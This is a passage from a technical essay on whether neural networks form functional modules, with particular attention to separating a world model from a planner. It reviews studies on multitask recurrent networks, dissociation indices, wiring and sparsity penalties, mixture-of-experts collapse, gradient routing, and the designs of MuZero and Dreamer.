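Neuroscientists faced the same problem in recurrent networks trained on tasks like those they give to monkeys. In 2019, one group trained networks of 256 units on 20 such tasks, including remembering a direction and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. The units in their main network formed about 15 clusters, and removing a cluster mainly impaired particular families of tasks.

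Whether clusters formed depended mostly on the nonlinear function. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), is always positive and has no upper limit, while tanh levels off at −1 and 1. More than 80% of networks with softplus or the similar ReLU function had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or its non-negative version had only two, the fewest the clustering algorithm could report.

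In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated what such networks reuse by looking for fixed points, which are states where the activations stay constant if the input does. Tasks that require remembering a direction used the same ring of fixed points, with each place on the ring standing for a direction. The researchers call reusable patterns like this dynamical motifs. When activations could only be positive, clusters of units carried out the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired particular functions.

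The double-addition networks lacked this kind of reuse. The tasks that Driscoll and colleagues studied share inputs and outputs, which may explain the difference. Networks nearly ten times larger also shared motifs, so the sharing doesn't seem to result from a shortage of units.

The amount of sharing can also depend on what a task requires. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. During the cue that told the networks which task to perform, four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, which presented the options in sequence and required working memory, used a subspace nearly perpendicular to the others.

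### Units, rotations and linear maps

The missing clusters in tanh networks could mean that their functions are inseparable or just that the functions don't line up with individual units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this by transforming the list of activations h:

z = Qh

They divide z into a block z_A for one function, a block z_B for another and a remainder. How much freedom Q has determines the level of modularity:

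- At the unit level, Q only reorders the neurons, so each function must have its own.
- At the orthogonal level, Q is a rotation, so each function must have its own set of directions, perpendicular to the other's.
- At the linear level, Q can also stretch and shear the space, so the two sets of directions needn't be perpendicular.

A rotation can separate m and p because their directions are perpendicular. Suppose instead that two variables x and y produce the activations

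a₁ = x + 0.8y

a₂ = 0.6y

The directions for x and y are only 37 degrees apart, so no rotation can give each its own axis. A linear map can still separate them, since x = a₁ − 1.33a₂ and y = 1.67a₂, but it distorts the space. Researchers measure this distortion by the condition number, the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest. It is 1 for a rotation and 3 here, and it grows as the two directions get closer. Saha and colleagues penalise high condition numbers to keep the map from stretching some directions far more than others.

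To train Q, they keep the network fixed and record its activations during both tasks. They train Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

loss = error of f_A(z_A) on task A + error of f_B(z_B) on task B + penalty

The penalty depends on the level. This loss rewards each block for containing enough information for its own task, but doesn't directly reward a double dissociation. However, the researchers compute a rough dissociation score every 100 rounds of training and keep the version of Q that scores best, so their choice of Q isn't independent of the result they are looking for.

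They then run the network on 500 new trials of each task. At every time step, they convert the activations to z, set one block of z to zero, convert back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. They measure accuracy from the network's own output, so the result can't come from the trained readouts.

### The dissociation index

The double dissociation index, or DDI, combines four drops in accuracy. Removing a block should cause a large "targeted" drop on its own task and a small "collateral" drop on the other. The index is

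DDI = max(0, smaller targeted drop − larger collateral drop)

In one experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy information about motion and colour at the same time, and a context signal indicated which to judge. The table shows their average accuracy after linear ablations.

| Part removed | Motion correct | Colour correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
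| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remaining dimensions | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The targeted drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is the smaller targeted drop minus the larger collateral drop, 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Because a random guess is right half the time, even a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37. The remaining dimensions matter equally for both tasks. Reordering or rotating the units gave an index near zero in these networks, whatever the size of the subspaces.

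Saha and colleagues also tried removing only the direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal. That direction accounted for 77% of the variance in the signal, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The index levelled off only when each subspace had about 15 to 20 dimensions.

For their main test, they trained networks on 11 of the tasks from the 2019 work and compared two that have little in common. In the "Anti" task, the network responds in the opposite direction to a stimulus. In "DM1", it reports which of two stimuli is stronger.

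| Measure | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units specialised for one task | 74% | 30% |
| DDI, individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| DDI, rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| DDI, linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better way to assign units to tasks raised the tanh network's unit-level score only to 0.08. The tanh result supports Driscoll and colleagues' suggestion that these networks have functional structure that doesn't follow individual units. It also means a lack of clusters is weak evidence against modules.

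The exact scores are uncertain. The 0.47 is the best result across all the subspace sizes and condition-number settings the researchers tried, so it may be somewhat optimistic. The search can also miss a good map. For softplus, it reached 0.73 with rotations but only 0.70 with linear maps, even though every rotation is a linear map and the best linear map should therefore score at least as well as the best rotation.

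### Would a flexible enough map find modules anywhere?

Saha and colleagues tested whether training a linear map could make two tasks seem separate whatever the network is like inside, since a map on 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers. For each map learned on the motion and colour networks, they made 100 random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching but different directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers before training Q, the index averaged 0.01.

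They also tried two pairs of tasks that share much of their computation. One paired DM1 with a version that has a delay between the two stimuli, and the other paired DM1 with a version in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. The best linear index for either pair was about 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks.

Together, these controls rule out the simplest form of the objection. Flexibility alone doesn't produce a double dissociation, and a map that had only memorised its training examples would be unlikely to work on new trials. The limit on stretching is less reassuring, since some maps in the image experiments had condition numbers of around 10,000, but the researchers found that the separation worked across a wide range of condition numbers.

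The index can't show whether two separate subspaces do different things. It might also have given the two copies of the adder a high score. In the multitask networks, each task has its own trials and its own input signal, so the network could use a different region of activation space for each task even if the calculations were alike. Some pairs of tasks overlapped despite having separate input signals, which is evidence against this explanation. Even so, tasks with separate subspaces still share machinery, because the same recurrent weights update both subspaces.

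### Retrieval is weaker evidence than ablation

Saha and colleagues also examined image and language models, but did not measure how ablation affected the models' performance. For images, they combined 800 photographs with 800 painting styles. They trained Q so that versions of the same photograph had similar values in a "content" subspace, while different photographs in the same style had similar values in a "style" subspace. They then looked up the nearest neighbours of new images in each subspace.

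A linear map separated content from style well in Swin-Base, an image transformer. An image's neighbours in the style subspace were 16.1 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 when the map was a rotation and 1.1 when it only reordered the neurons. Shuffling the content and style labels removed the effect. Most other image models gave similar results, but style retrieval was weak in ResNets.

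The results for grammar and meaning in language models were similar. In Pythia 410M, a sentence with the same grammar ranked first 94% less often in the meaning subspace than in the grammar subspace. With reordered neurons, the difference was only 33%.

These experiments measure retrieval, although the paper's abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation. They show that the activations contain content and style in a separable form, not that the model depends on one subspace to recognise objects and on the other to judge textures. A model can contain information that it barely depends on, as with the motion direction, which was easy to read but hardly mattered when removed. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the next step is to remove the content subspace and test whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

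### A planner needs the world model's results

In the pairs of tasks that separated well, neither task depends on the other's output. For example, a network can judge colour without judging motion. A planner, however, depends on the world model's forecasts, so damage to the world model should impair both forecasting and planning.

The invented figures for the maze agent show what this does to the index. Removing its transition model lowered forecasting by 46 points and maze-solving by 55. Removing its planner lowered maze-solving by 55 points and forecasting by 1. The index is

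DDI = max(0, 0.46 − 0.55) = 0

The agent has separate parts by design, but it gets the same score as one with no separation. The near-zero scores for overlapping tasks could be misleading for the same reason. The delayed comparison needs everything the ordinary one does, plus memory. The network might have a separable memory component and still score near zero, because the index doesn't count one-sided dissociations.

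A one-sided measure would suit a planner better. One option is to subtract the drop in forecasting from the drop in maze-solving:

planner selectivity = drop in maze-solving − drop in forecasting

For the maze agent, this value is 0.54 after damage to the planner, 0.42 after damage to random neurons, and 0.09 after damage to the transition model. The comparison is fair because all three kinds of damage lowered maze-solving by the same amount.

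### Running the test on a planning agent

To train Q on such an agent, experimenters would need examples in which the plan and the transitions vary independently. They could move the goal, which changes the best route but not where any move leads, or turn some distant floor to ice, which changes where some moves lead but not the best route. They would train one block of z to predict the result of any named move and the other to predict the agent's route. The named moves must include some outside the agent's plan, or the first block could do well by storing the route.

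The forecasts in the ablation test would have to come from the agent's own output. If a trained readout took them directly from the world-model block, setting the planning block to zero couldn't change them at that moment, however entangled the network was. If the agent had no forecasting output, the experimenters would have to let it run for several more steps after the ablation before reading its forecasts, so that any damage had time to spread.

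Experimenters could then repeat the test with a false landing square, this time editing only the world-model block, and the agent should change its route. If they edited the planning block to favour another route, the agent's forecasts for named moves should stay the same. The experiment would also need the controls that Saha and colleagues used, with random maps and shuffled answers, as well as new mazes and goals.

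The Sokoban agent would be a natural candidate, because researchers already know roughly what its path channels do. A single 96 × 96 map, applied at every square, could cover all its channels. But the map would probably not separate the plan from its value, since the strength of the same activations serves as both. It also would not isolate the transition rule, which is in the kernels. Researchers could look for that rule with a weight mask trained only on forecasts, but the mask might also capture how the planner compares paths, because the same kernels extend paths and carry value along them.

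## What makes training produce modules?

An ordinary loss depends only on a network's outputs, so it gives training no direct reason to keep a transition rule apart from a way of comparing paths. If two layers have no nonlinear function between them, for example, we can rotate the activations h that pass from one to the other and build the reverse rotation into the next table of weights V:

Vh = (VQ⁻¹)(Qh)

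In a linear network, the next layer's weights can undo any rotation of the hidden activations, so the output and the loss stay the same whether the world model and the plan have their own neurons or share all of them. Nonlinear activation functions rule out most such rotations because they act on each neuron individually, but the loss still has no term that rewards separate parts, so if separate parts appear, something else must favour them. Researchers have looked for the cause in the tasks that networks learn and in the resources needed to run them, and some have changed the training process to encourage separation.

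### Changing goals and costly connections

Two influential answers come from simulated evolution, which copies networks with random changes and keeps those that perform best. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) summarises both.

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules evolve when the goal keeps changing but successive goals share subgoals. Suppose a network has to report whether two pictures both contain a face, and the goal then changes to reporting whether either one does. A network with a separate detector for each picture only has to change how it combines the two answers, while one that mixes the pictures from the start may have to change throughout. The network with separate detectors can adapt in fewer generations, so its descendants take over the population.

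Changing goals usually produced only limited modularity, though. In 2013, Clune, Mouret and Lipson proposed a second pressure, selection that penalizes connections. If two detectors don't depend on each other's results, removing the connections between them doesn't hurt performance, so the penalty should eliminate those connections first. Clune and his colleagues suggested that this penalty causes modules to form and that changing goals help maintain them.

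The first mechanism may not apply to gradient descent. A random mutation in a tangled network is likely to break something, so networks that can adapt through a few local changes have an advantage. Gradient descent calculates a useful direction for every weight and adjusts all the weights at once, so it depends less on changes being local. An agent trained on many goals also usually gets them mixed together, with the current goal as part of its input, so it doesn't have to be rewired when the goal changes.

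Connection costs are easier to carry over, because a programmer can add them to the loss or remove weak connections during training. Patil and colleagues' results with small logic networks fit this idea, since the deeper networks separated their two independent tasks only after pruning.

### Which variables get their own neurons?

A third pressure comes from the combinations of values that occur in the training data. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks under two constraints borrowed from biology. Activations can't be negative, and the network should use as little energy as possible. Energy here means the squares of the activations plus a penalty for large weights.

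The two variables m and p from the earlier example show how this works. With one neuron each, the activations are

a₁ = m + b and a₂ = p + b

With mixed neurons, they are

a₁ = (m + p + b)/√2 and a₂ = (m − p + b)/√2

The constant b must be just large enough to keep every activation at zero or above. Dividing by √2 keeps the weights the same size overall, so only the activations affect the comparison. The table gives the average of a₁² + a₂² for two invented data sets, each with four equally common examples.

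| Values of (m, p) that occur | Energy with separate neurons | Energy with mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

In the first data set, m and p are sometimes both at their minimum, so the mixed neurons need b = 2, while separate neurons need only b = 1. In the second, m + p and m − p never fall below −1, so b = 1 is enough for the mixed neurons too, and they use less energy than separate neurons. The variables are uncorrelated in both data sets, but the data sets differ in the variables' joint range, meaning which combinations of values can occur.

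Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact version of this result for linear networks that encode variables and then recover them perfectly. If the extreme values of every pair of variables occur in all combinations, the most efficient code gives each variable its own neurons. Correlation also matters, but surprisingly little. In one test, removing a single example from the data changed the most efficient code from one that separates the variables to one that mixes them.

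The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks, where the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In one experiment, a network was trained to take an image with a single lit pixel and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When the data included every combination of region and position, each hidden neuron responded to only one of the two variables. Removing combinations of extreme values made neurons mix the variables strongly. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or correlating the variables without excluding any extreme combinations, had much less effect.

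Without the biological constraints, the network mixed even independent variables. Ordinary training often includes milder versions of these constraints, since the common ReLU function never gives a negative output and many programmers penalise large weights. This may help explain why Driscoll and colleagues found clusters of specialised units in networks with only positive activations, while most tanh networks in the 2019 work on the same kinds of task had hardly any.

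The experiment closest to a world model used a linear recurrent network that moved through simulated rooms. Researchers trained it to report its position and its displacement from a reward. When the reward was always in one of two fixed places, neurons came to encode a mixture of position and reward. When the reward was in a random place in at least some of the rooms, separate neurons encoded the two. This separation held even when position and reward were strongly correlated, as long as every combination remained possible.

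Dorrell and colleagues use this result to explain two rodent studies that seem to conflict. Cells that encode position also responded to reward when the possible reward sites were fixed for the day, but they encoded only position when the animals spent part of the time foraging for randomly placed rewards.

The theory probably exaggerates the importance of rare examples, because it requires perfect recovery of every variable. When some errors were allowed, the network ignored very improbable cases. The theory also covers only where a network stores variables, not which weights compute them.

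Another of their experiments shows how evidence for mixing can mislead. A network tracked its displacement from three objects, using separate neurons for each. The objects' positions were correlated, so an experimenter who knew about only two of them would have concluded that the third object's neurons responded to a mixture of the other two. Some neurons that seem to mix a map with a plan could likewise encode a single variable that nobody has measured.

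### Adding a charge for wiring

Brains have to pay for long connections, while in an artificial network a weight between distant neurons costs no more than one between neighbours. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, therefore give every neuron a position in space and charge for the length of its connections. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, uses the loss

loss = prediction error + λ (Σ d_ij |w_ij| + y Σ |b_i|)

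where w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, b_i is a neuron's bias, and λ sets the strength of the charge. The constant y is the spacing between layers. If all distances were equal, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero wherever they are. The training program also swaps neurons within a layer from time to time if this shortens the wiring. Gradient descent can't easily make such swaps, because it would have to pass through worse networks on the way.

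In one task, the network had four inputs and two outputs, and each output depended on a different pair of inputs. Training produced two parallel modules with no visible connections between them. Another task was to compute

y = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²]

Here one layer was left with a single active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the square root. This result is more interesting for planning, because a planner uses a world model's results rather than solving an unrelated problem alongside it. A penalty on wiring could favour a narrow connection between the world model and the planner, if forecasts can be summarised in a few numbers.

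However, structurally separate modules don't always have different functions. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three easily visible modules, but they all worked on the same calculation, and their outputs appeared to act as votes for the answer. Removing any one module lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

Accuracy fell slightly on simple classification tasks, for example from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. On the three formula-fitting tasks, the error rose by anywhere from about 25% to a factor of eleven, but it remained low in absolute terms. *Growing Brains* (2023) applies the same kind of penalty to recurrent networks that learn 20 tasks.

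Filan and colleagues tried to encourage clusters without giving neurons positions. Small eigenvalues in their clustering method mean that a network divides easily, so they penalised the second, third and fourth smallest:

loss = classification error + 0.1 × (λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄)

They tested this on small networks that classify shrunken images of digits.

| Training | Share of a cluster's connections that lead out | Same share after shuffling | Test accuracy |
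|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 84% | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 74% | 68% | 95.9% |
| Pruned | 59% | 62% | 93.4% |
| Pruned, with penalty | 46% | 53% | 89.6% |

The penalty reduced the connections between clusters both with and without pruning. Without pruning, though, the shuffled versions of the penalised networks were even easier to divide into clusters than the networks themselves, so the penalty seems to have changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement. With pruning, seven of ten penalised networks were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled versions, compared with four of ten without the penalty, but the penalty also lowered accuracy by almost four percentage points.

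Starting training from a clustered network takes less compute. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten labels, then multiplied the initial weights between neurons with different labels by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same label by 4.6, which kept the average size of the weights the same. After training as usual, the fully connected networks were more clusterable, with no loss of test accuracy. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks, the family that includes the Sokoban agent.

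Because the group labels are random, the groups can only acquire their roles through training. Neither this method nor the eigenvalue penalty would make one group learn transitions and another learn to plan.

### Sparse weights and separate tasks

An even simpler charge ignores both distance and clusters. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks on five calculations with pairs of seven-bit binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each calculation had its own outputs, but all five shared three hidden layers. The loss was

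loss = average error on the five tasks + l × Ω

where Ω adds up the average absolute size of the weights in each layer and l sets the strength of the penalty. This is an L1 penalty, which makes many weights unnecessary.

To find the part responsible for a task, the researchers removed each weight in turn and measured how much that task's output changed. They then kept the weights with the largest effects, up to a quarter of each layer, and switched off the rest together. With a strong enough penalty, the remaining subnetwork was small and did its own task almost as well as the full network, but did worse on the others. Without a penalty, the subnetworks were larger and did their own tasks less well.

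Most of this specialisation was in later layers. Shi and colleagues measured it with a score that rises as each weight's influence is concentrated on fewer tasks. In the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with l = 5. The first hidden layer remained comparatively unspecialised, probably because the tasks could share early processing of the same inputs. An L2 penalty, which shrinks large weights but pushes few to zero, produced larger subnetworks and less specialisation.

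The researchers then tried reusing the subnetworks to compute a(a + b). In one route, they ran the addition subnetwork and gave its answer, along with a, to the multiplication subnetwork. In the other, they computed a² + ab with the subnetworks for squaring, multiplication and addition. Both routes worked without retraining, and at the two strongest penalties tested, both were at least as accurate as the full network on a(a + b).

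Each subnetwork ran from the network's ordinary inputs to its ordinary outputs. The researchers rounded each intermediate answer and encoded it as a new input. The experiment shows that a subnetwork can perform a function repeatedly, but not that one internal part can use another's internal signals. Subnetworks trained without the penalty could also be combined, but they were larger.

The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues count the fraction of correct output bits, and random guessing would get half of them right. They then divide each subnetwork's accuracy by that of the full network trained with the same penalty, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty itself reduced accuracy.

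Each task had its own output and correct answers, which makes the tasks easier to separate than a world model and a planner in an agent trained only on reward. If an agent also had to forecast the result of any specified move, researchers could use the same method to look for a small subnetwork that makes the forecasts. They could then test whether it is a reusable transition model by having an ordinary search program run it repeatedly.

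### Why modules may not specialise

Instead of hoping for modules to form, designers can supply several and let them compete. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto proposed an architecture in which several expert networks compete to learn each training example, so that different experts come to learn different tasks. Modern mixture-of-experts models use a similar principle. They combine the outputs of M modules as

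y = Σ p_m y_m

where y_m is the answer of module m and p_m is the weight that the network gives it. End-to-end training adjusts both the modules and the choice between them.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models to find out how well this works. Their data came from between 2 and 32 known rules. In the simplest version, an input has two parts and a label c that specifies the rule, and the correct answer is

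y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Each rule c has its own constants α and β. The modular networks had one module per rule, so each module could specialise in a different rule.

The researchers compared ordinary networks, modular networks that learned how to divide the work among their modules, and modular networks whose division was fixed in advance. The fixed division usually gave the best performance, especially with many rules. Modular networks that learned their own division were often only slightly better than ordinary networks. Some of their modules went unused while others handled several rules, and both problems became worse as the number of rules increased. Giving the routing mechanism only the rule label as input helped a little but didn't solve either problem.

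One measure of this failure, called collapse, is

collapse = 1 − R × (share of examples handled by the least-used module)

where R is the number of modules. With four modules, it is 0 if each handles a quarter of the examples and 1 if one of them handles none.

Collapse can reinforce itself. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, explain that a module with a small early advantage receives more examples, improves more, and then receives still more. Gradient descent follows immediate improvements, so it can miss a better division among modules. The same problem applies to a world model and a planner, because early training may reward shortcuts that make a reusable transition model less likely to develop, even if the agent would eventually do better with one.

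### Does penalising connections give modules a role?

Rossigneux and Haroun designed a loss to prevent collapse. They divide a layer into groups of neurons and let the group with the strongest activation handle each image, switching off the others. For an image x, let q(x) be the list of shares that the groups would receive if the choice were gradual. The loss is

loss = classification error + α [average of H(q(x)) − H(average of q(x))]

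Entropy, H, is zero when one group has the entire share and highest when all groups have equal shares. The first entropy term pushes the network to choose one group for each image, and the second pushes it to use all the groups across images. Neither term uses the correct class.

They compared this method with Golechha and colleagues' 2025 clusterability penalty, which encourages weights to concentrate inside groups chosen in advance. The table shows results for a network with four groups and 100 image classes. To measure selective damage, the researchers assigned each class to the group it activated most, then removed that group. The score is the fall in accuracy on the group's own classes minus the average fall on the other classes.

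| Training | Accuracy | Information that the chosen group gives about the class | Selective damage, second layer | Selective damage, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Competition between groups | 57.8% | 0.65 | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |

The information measure would be about 1.39 if the image's class always determined the group and all four groups were equally common. Competition clearly made the groups more specialised by this measure. Similar classes, such as different dog breeds, also shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance.

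Rossigneux and Haroun's results only partly support their claim that the clusterability penalty damages accuracy and doesn't give modules meaningful roles. The penalty lowered accuracy by about one percentage point here, almost exactly as much as their own method did. On CIFAR-100, another image dataset, the penalised network scored 49.0%, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training, although the variation between runs was larger than that difference.

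In the damage test, the penalty seems to have produced some functional differences between groups, even though the chosen group reveals little about an image's class. In the second layer, removing a group caused more selective damage in a penalised network than in one trained with competition, where the damage was hardly more selective than in an ordinary network. However, most classes in the penalised networks were concentrated in two or three of the four groups, while competition spread them almost perfectly evenly.

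Competition of this kind is poorly suited to separating a world model from a planner, because it assigns each input to one group, and an agent choosing a route needs both for the same input. Even if the competition succeeded, one group might handle all the icy mazes and another all the dry ones, each with a complete map and planner.

### Sending gradients to chosen neurons

Researchers can control more directly where learning happens. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the loss unchanged but restrict which weights each example can update. Gradients normally travel backward from the loss through the whole network. With gradient routing, an activation a passes to the next layer as

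g × a + (1 − g) × stop(a)

The mask g is 1 where the example may update the network and 0 where it may not. The function stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The mask therefore doesn't change the network's output on an example, but a 0 prevents the example from adjusting earlier weights through that activation.

In one experiment, a network compressed images of digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. The researchers sent the gradients for digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and the gradients for 5 to 9 to the second half. They added an L1 penalty on the 32 numbers to discourage each half from storing information about the other's digits. A decoder trained only on the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blurry image for every digit from 0 to 4.

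The separation was less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues sent gradients for 20 virology-related words and word fragments to a small set of neurons in the first eight layers. Removing those neurons increased loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational texts. The damage became selective only after the researchers briefly retrained the model on ordinary text. They then gave it two biology examples to see how easily the knowledge returned, and loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

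Even with these limits, the method affected more than the words the researchers had chosen. The loss on biology texts remained higher even when they excluded the 20 routed words. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single activation, which also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned something useful for related examples, there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. But in a smaller language model trained on children's stories, the method also worsened performance on the stories the researchers wanted to preserve, in proportion to the amount of routed data.

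The researchers also tried the method on a reinforcement learning agent that moved around a five-by-five grid with two final squares, a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to reach the diamond, but only some episodes had labels showing which square it reached. The agent had two expert networks and a third network that chose how much to use each. In labelled episodes that ended at a final square, gradients went only to the expert for that square. Using the diamond expert alone then steered the agent towards diamonds, even in episodes without labels. With labels for 5% of final squares, this worked about as well as the other training methods did with six times as many labels.

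These experts differ in their goals. Each received the full state of the grid and could choose moves by itself, so each may have learned separately how moves change the agent's position. Separating experts by goal could make unwanted goals easier to remove, which is useful for alignment, but it doesn't produce a world model that different goals can share.

To separate a world model from a planner, a programmer would have to send errors in predicting the next state to one region of the network and errors in choosing actions to another. Agents with a built-in model component have a separate prediction error to send, but agents trained only on reward don't.

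### Would many goals separate the world model from the planner?

The best reason to expect a reusable world model is that an agent may have many goals in the same environment. In a maze with 100 squares and four possible moves from each, an agent with a single goal could memorise the best move from every square, which takes 100 entries. A table of transitions would take 400, and the agent would still need a way to search it. With 100 possible goals, memorising every best move would take 10,000 entries, but the transition table would stay the same size. A network that has limited capacity or is trained with a penalty on its weights should therefore benefit more from a shared model as the number of goals grows.

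A network trained on one fixed reward benefits much less from separating what happens from what is desirable. If the red square is always in the top right corner, the network can learn "go up unless blocked" without learning where each move leads. It can also combine facts about the maze with their value for reaching that square. It might represent a dead end and a square far from the goal simply as "bad places", even though they are bad for different reasons and a different goal would make one of them good.

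The theorems by Richens and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues fit the first half of this argument, but neither shows that the world model occupies its own part of the network. The efficiency of reuse explains why several goals would share a transition rule, but the planner could still use the same weights as that rule.

Dorrell and colleagues' theory also gives a reason to expect separation. If any goal can occur with any position or layout, the map and the goal should get separate neurons under the theory's conditions. But the plan depends on both, so some combinations of map and plan should never occur. For example, an agent with a wall on its right should never plan to move right, so the theory doesn't guarantee separate neurons for the map and the plan. Training on many goals might therefore separate the map from the goal more readily than from the plan.

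The strongest objection is that networks can handle many goals in other ways. They can learn a heuristic that works for most goals, such as heading towards the destination. They can also learn the same computation more than once, as some of Csordás and colleagues' networks did while they had free weights. An agent with a few goals and plenty of capacity could learn a complete set of rules for each goal. The number of goals relative to the size of the network therefore probably matters more than the number alone.

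The argument on the alignment forums about retargeting a search also depends partly on the effect of training on many goals. Such training should favour the heuristics Wentworth has in mind, which depend on the environment, because a shortcut for only one goal would help in fewer episodes. But it might also produce a large collection of shortcuts, each triggered by the goal it serves, which would be as hard to redirect as Stockfish's.

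The three Manhattan networks all had one street map and many destinations, but only the one trained on random walks learned a good map. Having many goals was therefore not enough. The random walks gave that network a wider variety of places, turns and destinations, and it kept its position signal separate from its goal compass. This fits the idea that the range of combinations matters, although Dorrell's theory doesn't cover transformers.

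The Sokoban agent shows that a network can learn a reusable transition rule without training on many goals. Its goal was always the same, but the walls and boxes changed from level to level, so a general rule for pushing boxes was more useful than memorised routes. The same kernels also carry the value of a path, as one might expect if a fixed goal gives training no reason to separate the value from the rule. But this is only one network, and it doesn't show whether changing the goal between levels would have moved the value outside those kernels.

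Dorrell and colleagues came close to a direct test with a recurrent network in simulated rooms, where they varied how freely rewards could move and looked for separate neurons. Fixed rewards led to mixing and random ones to separation, which supports the argument. But the researchers supplied the correct position and reward displacement as training targets, and the network never chose its own actions. An agent trained only on reward may not represent the reward's location at all if that location never changes.

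A test on planning agents would have to vary the number of goals while keeping the mazes, the network and the amount of training the same. Otherwise, a better transition model could come from seeing more mazes or training for longer. The researchers would also have to damage the planner and check whether the forecasts stay accurate, because an agent that does well on new goals may have a world model that is reusable but not separate from the planner.

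## What happens when the two parts are built in and trained together?

Engineers can build a world model into an agent rather than wait for one to form by itself. They give the agent one network that predicts the consequences of actions and a separate network or program that chooses which action to take. This design fixes which weights belong to each part, but what each part learns still depends on the errors it is trained to reduce.

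### Three sets of losses

Three common designs differ in which errors can change the world model.

| Design | Errors that shape the world model | How the agent picks an action |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | Search program |
| Dreamer | Images, rewards and next representations, plus some value errors | Actor network, without search |
| Frozen model | Next representations | Separate planner |

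MuZero comes from Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It has three learned functions:

s₀ = h(past observations)

(r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k−1}, a_k)

(p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)

The function h turns observations into activations s₀. The transition model g takes activations and a possible action, and returns the next activations and a predicted reward. The function f takes any set of activations and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of value. The tree search is hand-written, like Leela's, but it uses g instead of the rules of chess.

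For training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, feeds the real actions to g for K steps, and compares its predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ_k [error(r_k, actual reward) + error(v_k, return) + error(p_k, search's visit shares)] + c × Σ θ²

The return is the game's final result or, in Atari, the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The last term penalises large weights. Each error travels back through f, through every use of g, and into h, but no term compares s_k with a real state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition itself has no target. Schrittwieser and colleagues chose this design so that the agent could invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

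Dreamer also has to predict what it will observe. The version in Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, has a world model, a critic that estimates value and an actor that chooses actions. The world model's loss is

loss = prediction + dynamics + 0.1 × representation

prediction = −ln p(image) − ln p(reward) − ln p(whether the episode continues)

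dynamics = KL(stop(z), ẑ)

representation = KL(z, stop(ẑ))

Here z is the representation of the current image, and ẑ is the model's forecast of z from earlier images and actions. KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, and stop blocks gradients, as in gradient routing. The dynamics term therefore improves the forecast, while the representation term makes the representation easier to forecast. In Dreamer, either term stops affecting training once it is small enough.

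The actor and critic learn from sequences that the world model imagines:

critic loss = −Σ ln p(R_t | s_t)

actor loss = −Σ stop(A_t) × ln π(a_t | s_t) − bonus for varied actions

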